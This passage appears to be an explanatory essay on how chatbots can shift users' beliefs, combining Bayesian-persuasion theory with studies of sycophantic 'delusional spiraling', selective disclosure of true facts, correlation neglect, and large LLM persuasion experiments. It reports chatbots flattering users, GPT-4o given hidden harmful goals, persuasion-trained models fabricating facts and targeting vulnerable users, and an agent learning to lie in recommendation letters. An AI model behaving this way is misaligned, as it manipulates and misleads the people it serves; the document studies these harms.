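Few chatbot users know their chatbot's disclosure rule as precisely as the supplement user did. A user who mistakes a hand-picked trial for a typical one becomes too confident, even if she applies Bayes' theorem correctly. Over repeated conversations, these errors can add up until she is almost certain of something false.

### Forty rounds of true facts

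Suppose a claim is true, and each relevant fact supports it with probability 3/5. If the claim were false, that probability would be 2/5. In every round, a chatbot looks at two new facts and shows the user one of them. Its goal is to make her reject the claim, so it shows an opposing fact whenever it has one. It never makes anything up.

Both facts support the claim in 36% of rounds, so she sees an opposing fact in the other 64%. If the claim were false, she would see one in 84% of rounds. Starting from a belief of 50%, a single fact has these effects:

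| Fact shown | How often, if the claim is true | How often, if it is false | Her belief if she thinks the chatbot picks at random | Her belief if she knows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 64% | 84% | 40% | 43% |
| Supporting | 36% | 16% | 60% | 69% |

Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), make it easy to add up many rounds, because each fact then moves her by a fixed amount. A belief of 50% is 0 on this scale, 99% is 4.6 and 1% is −4.6. If she thinks the chatbot picks at random, a supporting fact adds 0.405 and an opposing one subtracts 0.405, so her average change per round is

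0.36 × 0.405 − 0.64 × 0.405 ≈ −0.11

At that speed, she is 99% sure the claim is false after about 40 rounds. By then the chatbot has looked at about 48 supporting facts and 32 opposing ones, and has shown her 14 of the supporting facts and 26 of the opposing ones.

If she knows the rule, an opposing fact subtracts only 0.27, because she expected one anyway, and a supporting fact adds 0.81:

0.36 × 0.81 − 0.64 × 0.27 ≈ +0.12

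She therefore moves toward the truth about as fast as the other user moves away from it. She learns faster than she would from one randomly chosen fact per round, which would add 0.08 on average, because when a chatbot that avoids supporting facts shows her one, she can tell that it had seen two.

If a user knows the rule for choosing messages and starts at 50%, the chance that they ever become 99% sure of the falsehood is at most 1/99, by Ville's inequality. This limit does not hold for a user who thinks the facts are chosen at random. Only about one such user in a thousand would become 99% sure of the truth before becoming 99% sure of the falsehood.

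She would also have trouble noticing the selection. If the claim were false and the chatbot picked facts at random, 60% of them would oppose the claim, compared with 64% of the facts she sees. She would need to see roughly 600 facts before that difference looked suspicious.

The person's beliefs still drift toward the falsehood if the chatbot is selective in more than 5/12 of the rounds, or about 42%, and picks at random in the rest. Below that share, her beliefs drift toward the truth, but more slowly than they would with an impartial source.

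### A chatbot that confirms what the user already thinks

This chatbot has a fixed target. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner, Ragan-Kelley and Tenenbaum (2026) studied a sycophantic one, which supports whatever the user currently believes. They wanted to explain "delusional spiraling", in which people come out of long chatbot conversations dangerously sure of outlandish ideas. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, reproduces their model, in which each round has four steps:

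1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random according to her belief. If she thinks the claim is 70% likely, she says it is true 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two facts, with the same probabilities of 3/5 and 2/5 as above.
3. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, the chatbot gives the reply that most strengthens the opinion she has just stated. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
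4. She updates by Bayes' theorem.

The claim is true, and she starts out 50% sure of it. A run counts as a catastrophic spiral if she becomes 99% sure that the claim is false.

Chandra and colleagues compared two types of chatbot and two types of user, simulating 10,000 conversations for each setting. The fabricating chatbot may invent facts, while the factual one can only choose between the two facts it has seen. The naive user is certain that the chatbot is impartial. The informed user knows how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies but not how often the chatbot is sycophantic (π). She starts by treating every value of π from 0 to 1 as equally likely and revises this during the conversation.

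| | Fabricating chatbot | Factual chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Naive user | Spirals rise from near zero at π = 0 to about half of all runs at π = 1 | Fewer spirals, but already significantly more at π = 0.1 than at π = 0 |
| Informed user | Far fewer spirals; significantly more than at π = 0 only for π between 0.1 and 0.5 | Fewer than for the naive user; significantly more than at π = 0 from π = 0.2 upward |

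In Konigsberg's 50-round replication with a naive user and a fabricating chatbot, 44.5% of runs ended in a spiral at π = 0.8 and 50.6% at π = 1. The second figure makes sense because a chatbot that always fabricates support ignores the facts. Whichever opinion gets ahead in the first few rounds wins, and when the user starts at 50%, either opinion is equally likely to get ahead.

Restricting the chatbot to true facts makes a false belief harder to sustain. A naive user who is nearly sure of the falsehood states it in almost every round. If the chatbot fabricates, most of what she hears supports the falsehood once π is above 1/6. A factual chatbot can support the falsehood only when it has seen a suitable fact, which raises the threshold to 5/12. Below these thresholds she tends to drift back toward the truth, although an unlucky run can first make her 99% confident in the falsehood.

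The informed user is safest when the chatbot agrees with her either very rarely or nearly always. If a fabricating chatbot agrees nearly every time, she works out that its replies are uninformative, and her confidence in her belief stays near 50%. At moderate rates, she still trusts it somewhat, and it agrees with her often enough to mislead her occasionally.

For informed users, the factual chatbot was more dangerous than the fabricating one. Chandra and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is harder to detect when the chatbot selects true facts than when it invents them. Another possible reason is that selected true facts still carry information, so informed users keep updating on them, and beliefs that move more reach 99% confidence more often in either direction.

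They also tested a chatbot that fabricates without regard to the user's opinion. It generally misled informed users less than the sycophantic chatbot did, except when it fabricated at least 80% of the time. At that rate, random fabrication is hard to detect because users have so little truth to compare it with.

### What "even an ideal Bayesian" means

Chandra and colleagues conclude that even an ideal Bayesian is vulnerable to delusional spiraling. This is correct if "ideal" means that she applies Bayes' theorem without mistakes and has no wish to believe one thing over another.

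The naive user is wrongly certain that the chatbot is impartial. Because she gives sycophancy a probability of zero, no evidence can make her suspect it, and she would go on trusting a chatbot that had agreed with her a thousand times in a row. The limits in Bayesian persuasion do not apply to her, because they assume a receiver who knows the disclosure rule.

The informed user comes much closer to meeting that assumption. Her picture of the chatbot is correct except that she doesn't know π, and her uncertainty about π is reasonable. Ville's inequality therefore applies to her if we average over the values of π she considers possible. Since she starts at 50%, her average chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood is at most 1/99. The chance can be higher than that at a particular value of π, but then it must be lower at others.

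Konigsberg's simulation results are well within this cap. At all six sycophancy rates he tried, fewer than 0.2% of informed users ended in a spiral. He ran only 800 to 1,500 conversations at each rate, so 0.2% is about two or three users. That is too few to detect the differences between rates that Chandra and colleagues found with 10,000.

Chandra and colleagues argue that even a tiny increase matters at scale, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. That is a fair point, but an impartial chatbot also misleads some people. If it showed one random true fact per round, and the user knew this, about 0.8% of users would still become 99% sure of the falsehood at some point by bad luck. The harm from sycophancy is the increase above that rate.

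The naive user doesn't set an upper bound on how well real people could resist, although Konigsberg describes the ideal Bayesian that way, arguing that if she is drawn into delusion, real people certainly will be. Someone who is worse at probability but distrusts flattery may do better than the naive user, and someone who never changes her mind can't spiral at all. Hardly anyone knows as much as the informed user, who has the exact formula for what a sycophantic chatbot will say. The gap between 44.5% and 0.2% mostly shows how much the outcome depends on what a person believes about the chatbot, and the model doesn't measure what people actually believe.

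### Follow-ups to the model

The follow-up papers extend the model instead of disputing it. Konigsberg adds a friend who talks with the user for ten rounds after the user's conversation with the chatbot, and who assumes the user is an ordinary honest source. If the chatbot was fully sycophantic and fabricated information, the friend's belief in the truth ended up 11 percentage points lower than if the chatbot had been impartial. For informed users, the gap was 10 points. Konigsberg concludes that wariness protects the user but not the people around her, because an informed user's moderate views don't put her friend on guard.

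That explanation doesn't fit Konigsberg's own model, in which the friend trusts everyone equally and is never on guard. A simpler explanation that does fit is that full sycophancy leaves informed users near 50% and splits naive users about evenly between truth and falsehood, so both groups average about 50% and give their friends about equally little information. Konigsberg compares these friends with friends of people who learned the truth from an impartial chatbot. So in the informed user's case, what he calls contagion seems to be mostly a lack of useful information rather than the spread of a false belief.

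When the user was informed *and* the chatbot was factual, Konigsberg found no detectable harm to the friend, who ended up 0.5 to 2.6 percentage points closer to the truth than with an impartial chatbot. He treats this difference as noise, which it may be, but it could also be real, because a user who knows how a source selects its facts can learn more from those facts than from randomly chosen ones, as in the 40-round example.

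Other follow-ups let the chatbot or the user's surroundings change. According to *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), the chatbot in a model by Gallacher becomes more or less sycophantic depending on how satisfied the user is, which speeds up the spiral. *Teacher Knows It Best* also examines whether a few well-connected people who are aware of the problem could stop delusions from spreading through a social network. In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), once sycophantic feedback passes a critical threshold, a user's opinion can settle in either of two stable positions, one of them delusional. The naive user's thresholds of 1/6 and 5/12 are a simple case of this behavior.

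### Growing certain without learning anything

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) analyzes a slightly different kind of sycophancy. The user tells the chatbot a hypothesis, again drawn at random according to her beliefs, and the chatbot produces an example of what she would see if that hypothesis were true. She mistakes the example for independent evidence from the real world.

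Her average belief doesn't move. She states each hypothesis with probability equal to her belief in it, so the examples she gets are distributed as she expected, and Bayes plausibility holds even though she is wrong about where they come from. But each example makes her more confident in some hypothesis, and over many rounds she becomes nearly certain of one. Which one depends on her starting beliefs and on chance, regardless of which is true.

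If she gives a false claim a 30% chance, she will end up convinced of it 30% of the time. If she had known the rule for choosing messages, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the claim would have been at most 0.4%. So an unchanged average belief does not protect her by itself. A rational receiver is protected against falsehoods when the messages she gets depend on the facts in the way she thinks they do.

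This user would also pass Augenblick and Rabin's movement test, because her beliefs move exactly as a well-informed Bayesian's would. To find the problem, researchers would have to check how often she is right when she says she is sure.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. Over three rounds, they told a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 their current guess and how sure they were, and it showed them another sequence that fit the true rule. If someone guesses "numbers that go up by two", then 8-10-12 seems to confirm the guess, but 2-8-14 refutes it. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose:

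| Chatbot's instructions | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Show random even numbers from a fixed list | 29.5% |
| Show sequences that contradict the guess | 14.1% |
| Praise the participant, with no instructions on sequences | 11.8% |
| Show sequences that fit the guess | 8.4% |
| None beyond running the game | 5.9% |

People who used the ordinary chatbot found the rule a fifth as often as those who saw random sequences. Their confidence also grew about as much as that of people whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses. The examples people saw mattered more than praise, which doesn't seem to have been the problem, since people did no worse with the flattering chatbot than with the ordinary one.

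The difference between confirming and contradicting sequences could be due to chance. More people dropped out of the random group than the confirming group before giving a final confidence rating (16% compared with 2%), so comparisons of confidence are less reliable than comparisons of who found the rule.

### Counting the same evidence more than once

A user who knows how a chatbot picks each message can still misjudge how the messages relate to one another. Suppose the supplement chatbot describes one genuine, typical trial, and a user's belief correctly rises from 30% to 63%. If it describes the same trial in two later conversations, worded so that she mistakes it for two new trials, her belief rises to 96%.

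Correlation neglect is economists' term for treating sources as independent when they aren't. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin prove in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* that this mistake removes the limit on persuasion. With enough sources, the sender can bring the person as close as it likes to any belief it chooses, with a probability approaching 100%, whether the claim is true or false. This holds even though the person knows how accurate each source is by itself and the sender must follow its rule for choosing messages.

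The prosecutor, for example, could order several forensic tests that always give the same result, while the judge believes that they make their mistakes independently. Each test flags every guilty defendant, and the judge knows its false-positive rate. The more tests he orders, the less informative each one has to be:

| Number of tests | False-positive rate of each | Defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|
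| 1 | 43% | 60% |
| 2 | 65% | 76% |
| 5 | 84% | 89% |
| 10 | 92% | 94% |

Repetition is enough for a sender who always wants the same verdict. Levy and colleagues also consider a sender who wants the receiver to believe a claim when it is false and reject it when it is true. The claim is 50% likely to be true, and the sender succeeds if it makes her at least 67% confident in the wrong answer. With one source, it can do this a third of the time. Two sources that always agree raise this to 41%, but adding more such sources can never raise it past 50%, because each source must still point to the truth more often than not.

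The sender can do better by planning how its sources disagree. Suppose it has ten sources that are each right 60% of the time. When the claim is true, all ten support it in a third of cases, and four support it and six oppose it in the other two-thirds. Each source is then right 60% of the time (1/3 × 100% + 2/3 × 40%), just as the receiver believes, so an auditor who checked the sources one by one would find nothing wrong. But the receiver sees a 6-to-4 split against the truth two-thirds of the time, which is enough to mislead her.

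Levy and colleagues call this a worst case, since the receiver never suspects that her sources are connected and the sender may have many sources. Still, a prosecutor with only two tests already wins convictions in 76% of cases. Over months, a chatbot has many chances to present one study as several, and it could easily do so unintentionally if many websites repeat the same press release.

### Predictable mistakes and wrong starting points

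Other errors move the limit without removing it. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) studies a receiver whose belief after a message is always some fixed distortion of the correct one. Many biases that psychologists have described fit this pattern. Bayes plausibility still holds for the *correct* posteriors, however she distorts them, so the sender can use the same string-over-the-graph method as before. The graph now has to show what the receiver does at each correct posterior instead of at each belief she holds.

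The only number that changes for the prosecutor is the correct probability of guilt at which the judge convicts. The prosecutor's highest possible conviction rate is 30% divided by that probability.

| Judge | Correct probability of guilt at which she convicts | Highest conviction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Updates correctly | 50% | 60% |
| Moves only half as far from her prior as she should | 70% | 43% |
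| Ignores how common guilt is | 30% | 100% |

The last judge shows base-rate neglect. She treats guilt and innocence as equally likely before the test, so even a test that always returns "guilty" leaves her 50% sure of guilt, and she convicts everyone.

The judge in the middle row is harder to persuade than a rational one, so a receiver's mistakes can also hurt the sender. De Clippel and Zhang prove that no invertible distortion makes a receiver easier to persuade than a Bayesian in every situation, or harder in every situation. In one of their examples, a customer biased against a product is better off on average than she would be with correct beliefs.

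Correlation neglect falls outside their framework because the receiver's error depends on how the messages relate to each other, not just on the correct posterior. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) points to another difference that matters for repeated conversations. The order of the messages can change the final belief of a receiver who distorts each update, but not of one with correlation neglect. With the first kind of receiver, the sender can therefore also use the order to influence what she ends up believing.

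A wrong prior is a special case of a fixed distortion. Ricardo Alonso and Odilon Câmara studied persuasion when sender and receiver start from different priors, and de Clippel and Zhang show that their own method also covers this case. If the judge thinks 40% of defendants are guilty when 30% are, the prosecutor can get up to 77% of them convicted. If she thinks 15% are guilty, he can get at most 42% convicted.

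Having a wrong prior is much less dangerous for the person than misjudging how the sender picks its messages. If only her prior is wrong, the cap on false beliefs still holds in full, with her own prior in the formula. For example, if she starts at 50% on a false claim and knows how the sender picks its messages, it can bring her to 99% at most 1/99 of the time, even if almost all claims of that kind are false. This is because the cap depends on how likely each message is if the claim is true and if it is false, and a wrong prior doesn't affect her knowledge of either. Levy and colleagues likewise note that, in an example similar to their own, Alonso and Câmara's sender can't fully manipulate the receiver.

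### Explaining evidence she already has

A chatbot can also change someone's mind by explaining what she has already seen, without giving her any new evidence. In *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021), the receiver accepts an explanation if it makes the data look more likely than her own explanation does.

Suppose the supplement user has taken it for ten nights and slept badly for the first five and well for the last five. She assumes that she will sleep well 60% of the time if the supplement works and 40% of the time if it doesn't. Five good nights out of ten are equally likely whether or not it works, so her belief that it works stays at 30%. Then the chatbot tells her that the supplement takes five nights to build up. If that is true, she would expect a working supplement to produce the pattern she saw. Her data are about three times as likely overall under the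 chatbot's explanation as under her original assumption, so she accepts the explanation, and her belief that the supplement works rises to 76%.

She should have asked what the chatbot would have told her if the good nights had come first. It might have said that her body had got used to the supplement and needed a short break. If it has an explanation for every pattern, her belief goes up whatever happens. This can't happen to a receiver who knows how the chatbot chooses its messages, because under Bayes plausibility her expected belief after a message equals her belief before it. Her mistake is like that of the user who takes selected facts for random ones, except that here the chatbot has selected the explanation.

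Some limit does survive. By Bayes' theorem, the probability an explanation gives to the data, multiplied by the belief it leads to, is the probability that the claim is true *and* the data occur. This can't exceed her prior, so

belief after the explanation ≤ prior ÷ probability the explanation gives to the data

Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe this as a trade-off in which explanations that fit the data better move beliefs less. If her own explanation gave the data a 50% chance, she would accept only explanations that gave them at least 50%, and none of those could raise her belief from 30% to more than 60%. But her own explanation gave her exact sequence of ten nights a probability of less than 0.1%, so the limit allows any belief. The limit weakens as her data become more detailed. In the model, she also never marks an explanation down for being far-fetched, though many people would.

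Competition helps somewhat. A friend might point out that the user went on holiday after the fifth night. That explains the pattern equally well whether or not the supplement works, so it would bring her belief back to 30%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that rival persuaders tend to cancel out the data's effect on beliefs in this way. This protects her from the chatbot's story, but she also learns less from data that are informative.

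*Causal Persuasion* (2026) finds a similar difference between naive and sophisticated receivers in arguments about causes. In one case, the sender wants the receiver to think that two things are correlated only because something else affects both, when in fact one causes the other. A sophisticated receiver can't be persuaded of this, but a naive one sometimes can if the sender finds a real flaw elsewhere in the receiver's picture of how things are connected and offers a new picture that fits the data.

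Schwartzstein and Sunderam also show that a persuader facing several people does better if he can send each of them a tailored, private message. An explanation that fits one person's experience may fit another's badly, so a public speaker has to settle for one that suits them all. A chatbot that remembers which nights this user slept badly can fit its explanation to this user's experience alone.

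## Whether language models fit what they reveal to the person

To fit its explanation to one user's bad nights, a chatbot has to find out about them and then work out what to tell her and what to leave out. A language model could be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, using a game called MindGames.

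### A game in which telling everything fails

In each game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. In a scenario about AI policy, for example, each proposal can affect the safety of language models, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine facts about these effects, and the target knows five.

Suppose the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A. The target likes safety, speed and trust, and at first prefers proposal C. If the persuader reveals that A speeds up development and that C makes models less safe, the target switches to A. But if the persuader also reveals that B increases both speed and trust, the target chooses B.

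Moore and colleagues built every game so that the target keeps its first choice if it hears nothing, and moves to another proposal the persuader doesn't want if it hears everything. The persuader wins only by revealing two particular facts and holding back two others. A persuader who reveals facts at random wins at most 7.5% of games. The persuader could see what the target knew and liked in some games, and had to ask in the others.

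In the first experiment of *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), the target was a bot that answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information. It accepted every fact it was told, and persuaders couldn't give it false ones. The paper called the bot "naively rational" because it didn't account for what the persuader left out. This made it easier to mislead than the judge, but rhetoric had no effect on it.

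In the second experiment, people took the bot's place and played a role with assigned likes and dislikes, earning a $1 bonus each time they made the best choice for that role. In the third, people acted on their own values, which they had reported in a survey. The persuaders were other people and o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. They won this share of their games:

| Target | o3, had to ask | Humans, had to ask | o3, could see | Humans, could see |
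|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People playing a role | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

Against the bot, o3 did well only when it was given the bot's knowledge and values. Without that information, it asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts per game, while human persuaders asked 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts. Revealing five facts at random would win about 7% of games, so o3's questions don't seem to have helped. The 2025 paper found a similar pattern for o1-preview, an older OpenAI model, which won 78% of games with the information but did worse than humans without it.

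With people as targets, o3 won more often than human persuaders in every condition, though its lead was statistically significant only where it could see what the target knew and liked. These two experiments were small, and the 94% is 17 wins in 18 games. The researchers also excluded roughly half of all games because the target's first choice didn't fit her assigned or stated values.

### How o3 won people over without asking

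When o3 could learn what the role-playing targets knew and liked only by asking, it asked about once every two or three games and still won half of them. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 shows no sign of "planning theory of mind", the ability to work out how someone's beliefs and desires cause their choices and then plan how to change those choices. They think it relies on learned associations, such as which arguments usually go with a topic. If they are right, o3 can persuade people because people respond to much more than the right two facts.

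To check this, the researchers worked out what the bot would have chosen after the same messages. In the role-playing games where the persuader had to ask, o3 would have won 2% of the time instead of 51%, and human persuaders 2% instead of 34%, so neither owed much of their success to choosing the right facts.

Part of the difference is harmless, because the bot kept its first choice whenever another option looked equally good, while people were often willing to go along with the persuader. Judged by their assigned values, the role-players did as well as the bot in 81% of games, better in 19% and never worse. People also volunteered what they wanted, which helps a persuader who doesn't ask. o3 sometimes seemed to try to change people's values instead of what they knew, for instance by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems.

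Moore and colleagues acknowledge other possible explanations for o3's failure against the bot. It may have planned badly over several steps, lost track of what it had learned, or coped poorly with a partner that never helped. The language model that interpreted messages for the bot may also have made mistakes. Better planning or an instruction to ask first would easily fix some of these problems. Much stronger models have also followed o3, so its 6% result is weak evidence of what current models can do.

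A persuader may not need to know much about the person. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared human and AI persuaders over repeated rounds with feedback. It found that the language models persuaded people more often, and that the models' success depended more on their track record than the humans' success did. If people rely that much on a model's track record, it could build up trust by being right and then exploit that trust with the same plan for everyone.

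### Predicting how far one person will move

A sender that tailors its messages also needs some idea of how each person will react. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, collected a dataset called PUPPET that tests this. They had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain talk with GPT-4o about an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. In four of the six versions of the chat, GPT-4o had a hidden goal. Some goals were harmful, such as getting people to put more money into risky investments, and others were meant to benefit the user. Some versions also gave GPT-4o a profile of the user, including details such as their job, personality and moral values. Users rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat.

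Ratings changed by 15.7 points on average, but in both directions, so the net change was only about 3 points. The odds of moving toward the harmful belief were about twice as high when the chatbot had a harmful goal.

The researchers then gave four language models each transcript and the user's first rating, and asked them to predict the second. These are the correlations between predicted and actual change:

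| Model | Without the user's profile | With the profile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

The models' predictions account for about 15% to 21% of the variation. GPT-4o's predictions were off by 14.3 points on average. Predicting no change for anyone would have been off by 15.7 points, and two of the four models did slightly worse than that. The models could predict to some extent who would move and in which direction, but not how far.

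The profile clearly helped only DeepSeek, which fits with the small effect of personalization in large persuasion trials. A sender would also have a harder task than these models, because they had read the whole conversation, including the user's replies, while a sender has to predict the user's reaction before writing the message.

Signs of manipulation in the text were even less informative. Shen and colleagues tried nine automated measures from earlier research on manipulation and persuasion. Only an overall rating of persuasiveness was significantly correlated with the size of the change, and the correlation was just 0.14.

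### A chatbot that gives way

The theory assumes that the sender's goal stays fixed, but a real chatbot may drift toward the user's side. *Beyond One-Way Influence*, by Jiang, Guo and colleagues, reports this drift in a study with 266 participants. Two groups spent at least ten minutes debating a controversial topic with GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue against their views. For one of these groups, the chatbot also had a profile containing each user's background, general opinions and written argument on the topic. A control group read an opposing statement and could search the web.

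| Group | Average change in the person's view (five-point scale) | Average change in the chatbot's view |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.75 | none |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Chatbot with profile | 0.93 | 1.48 |

The differences between the groups of people could easily be due to chance. The chatbot's position also shifted, usually from firm opposition toward neutrality, and that shift is hard to attribute to chance. If anything, the chatbot conceded more when it had the profile. In six debates with the profile and one without it, the person moved so far that the person and the chatbot swapped positions, but these numbers are too small to establish a difference.

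An operator who relies on a simple instruction to push a view may get a chatbot that pushes it less and less as the user argues back. This protects the user from the operator's influence but exposes her to sycophancy. GPT-4o has a history of flattering its users, and other models may yield less when users argue back.

### What training teaches a persuader

The chatbots in these experiments had only instructions to guide them, but a developer can also train a model to persuade. Cheng and You tried this in a setting modeled on Bayesian persuasion, with language models as both sender and receiver. The receiver gave its opinion of a claim on a seven-point scale, heard the sender's case, and gave its opinion again. Before any such training, the senders moved a small Llama model by these amounts:

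| Sender | After one message | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |

Cheng and You attribute the jump over three rounds to senders adapting their strategies. They also found that larger models' messages became less alike as the rounds went on. But three rounds contain more argument than one, which could also explain the jump, and varied wording doesn't show that a sender was responding to its receiver. Separating the effect of adaptation from that of more argument would require a comparison with three messages written in advance.

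They then trained a much smaller Llama model by rewarding it whenever the receiver moved in its favor. Its gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38. Against a Mistral receiver not used in training, its gain rose from 1.34 to as much as 1.67, so what it learned wasn't specific to one receiver. In these tests, though, the choice of receiver mattered at least as much as the sender's skill. Even before training, the small model moved Mistral further than DeepSeek-R1 moved the Llama receiver.

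These receivers were unlike the judge, whose belief doesn't move on average. They didn't know the sender's rule, and most average gains were positive.

In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) came closer to the theory by showing the receiver key parts of the sender's instructions. In one of their examples, a professor writes recommendation letters for students, a third of whom are strong. An employer gains as much from hiring a strong student as it loses from hiring a weak one. The professor wants every student hired, so in theory the professor should praise all the strong students and half of the weak ones.

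The method leaves the language models unchanged and searches for better instructions, such as what tone a letter should take. It repeatedly looks for the instructions that work best for each side against the other side's current strategy. After about ten repetitions, neither side could gain much by changing its instructions. The sender described strong students accurately and exaggerated the merits of some weak ones, roughly as the theory predicts.

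When the same employer returned for several rounds and remembered earlier letters, the professor began fairly honestly and then discovered that lying was advantageous. After the employer retaliated, the professor settled on lying relatively little. Li and colleagues compare this to bargaining, since an employer who dislikes the professor's rule can ignore the letters, which leaves both sides worse off.

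Hiding the professor's instructions from the employer barely changed how often the professor lied. This result is harder to reconcile with the theory, which holds that persuasion works because of commitment. Li and colleagues suggest that reputation took the place of commitment. The employer may also have learned the rule from experience during the search, much like the buyer who learns from results. In either case, the letters suit a type of employer rather than a particular person.

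Training can also produce unintended targeting. In the 2024 simulations by Williams and colleagues, a model trained on user feedback learned to single out the few users who would reward harmful encouragement. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained two small Qwen models with a reward based only on how far the receiver's belief moved. After training, the models used over 25% more misaligned strategies and made up more than four times as many facts per game. This reward creates an incentive to invent facts whenever the receiver can't check them, a behavior that theories of verifiable disclosure rule out.

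Training may also supply the skill o3 lacked. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a method that probes a simulated target's belief during the conversation and rewards the persuader for intermediate progress. The trained persuader learned to diagnose the target first and then act on the diagnosis. It beat models that had only instructions and models rewarded only for the final result, and it also worked on simulated targets it hadn't trained with.

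### Why simulated users mislead

A persuader can practice on language models at little expense, but it may learn what works on them and not on people. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) compared language models with people. They had GPT-5 argue with people who reported their belief after each of its messages. Of the 84 people whose answers they grouped by pattern, 44 barely changed their belief. The other 40 ended up about 44 points closer to GPT-5's side on a 100-point scale, mostly because of a large early change, part of which they later reversed.

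By contrast, when ordinary language models played the part of a person, a deliberately bad persuader changed their beliefs more, on average, than GPT-5's arguments did. The bad persuader just repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false. On whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, for example, one simulated person's belief score stayed at about 3 out of 100 after GPT-5's arguments but rose from 3 to 92 after bare repetition.

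The choice of simulated user also changed which persuader looked best. Ranked against five recent models, the repeating persuader came second with ordinary simulated users but last with a simulated user whose beliefs the researchers tracked in a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that each argument raises or lowers. No real people heard the bare repetition, so the experiment doesn't show how much it would move them. A language model acting as judge gave the Bayesian version 81 points for how humanlike it was, real people 80 and the ordinary version 65. But when the simulated users had to reproduce the answers of particular people, the two versions did almost equally well.

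*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) paired each human participant with a language model that had to predict how that person's view would change after reading other people's messages. Six models failed altogether when they weren't given the person's starting belief. With it, they showed some promise but still couldn't predict which comments people would find convincing. A user's current belief may therefore be more useful to a sender than a long profile of the user.

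Simulated users can also be too easy to contradict. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compared simulated replies with what real people wrote next in the same chats. Pushback from its main GPT-based simulator depended far less than real users' pushback on whether the chatbot challenged or endorsed their stated position, and the simulator tended to repeat its request instead. It objected mostly when the chatbot was factually wrong, and even corrected the position it was supposed to hold. Another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude came closer to real users. A chatbot that practices on the main simulator learns little about how real people pressure it to agree.

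## How far one conversation moves people in experiments

Simulated users are a poor guide to how far a chatbot can change a person's views, but researchers have also run tens of thousands of persuasive conversations with real people. Most were about politics and lasted around ten minutes.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest experiments, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant talked with one of 19 language models instructed to change how strongly the participant agreed, on a scale from 0 to 100, with one of 707 politically balanced statements. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but conversations averaged seven.

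On average, people ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Among people who had initially disagreed with the statement, the effect was 15.2 points. In the version published in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved people by 15.9 points on average, and those who had initially disagreed by 26.1 points.

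Participants who only read a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o moved by 6.1 points, while those who had a conversation with it moved by about 9. The difference may come from the model responding to what people said, but a conversation also contains a lot more text, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adapting.

### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied several things separately. These are the average effects in points, with and without each change:

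| Change | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training (projected) | 10.6 | 12.2 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 8.6 | 11.8 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 7.3 | 9.6 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, commercial models | 9.8 | 10.4 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 10.6 |
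| Information about the user | 8.5 | 8.9 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are probably about the same size, so the difference between them comes from how OpenAI trained the model after its initial training on text. That difference is about twice the projected gain from a tenfold increase in computing power.

The researchers used a second model, called a reward model, to pick the most persuasive reply. They had trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the person's view. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model chose one based on the conversation so far. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, as high as the older GPT-4o's. A model that small can run on a laptop, outside the control of any AI company. Training a model to imitate the most successful earlier conversations made no clear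 difference.

Information about the user added only 0.43 points, or about 5% of the effect. The simplest of the three methods tested gave the model the user's initial rating and her written explanation of it. The other two used this information in training, along with details such as her age, ideology and party. No method added more than one point in any experiment.

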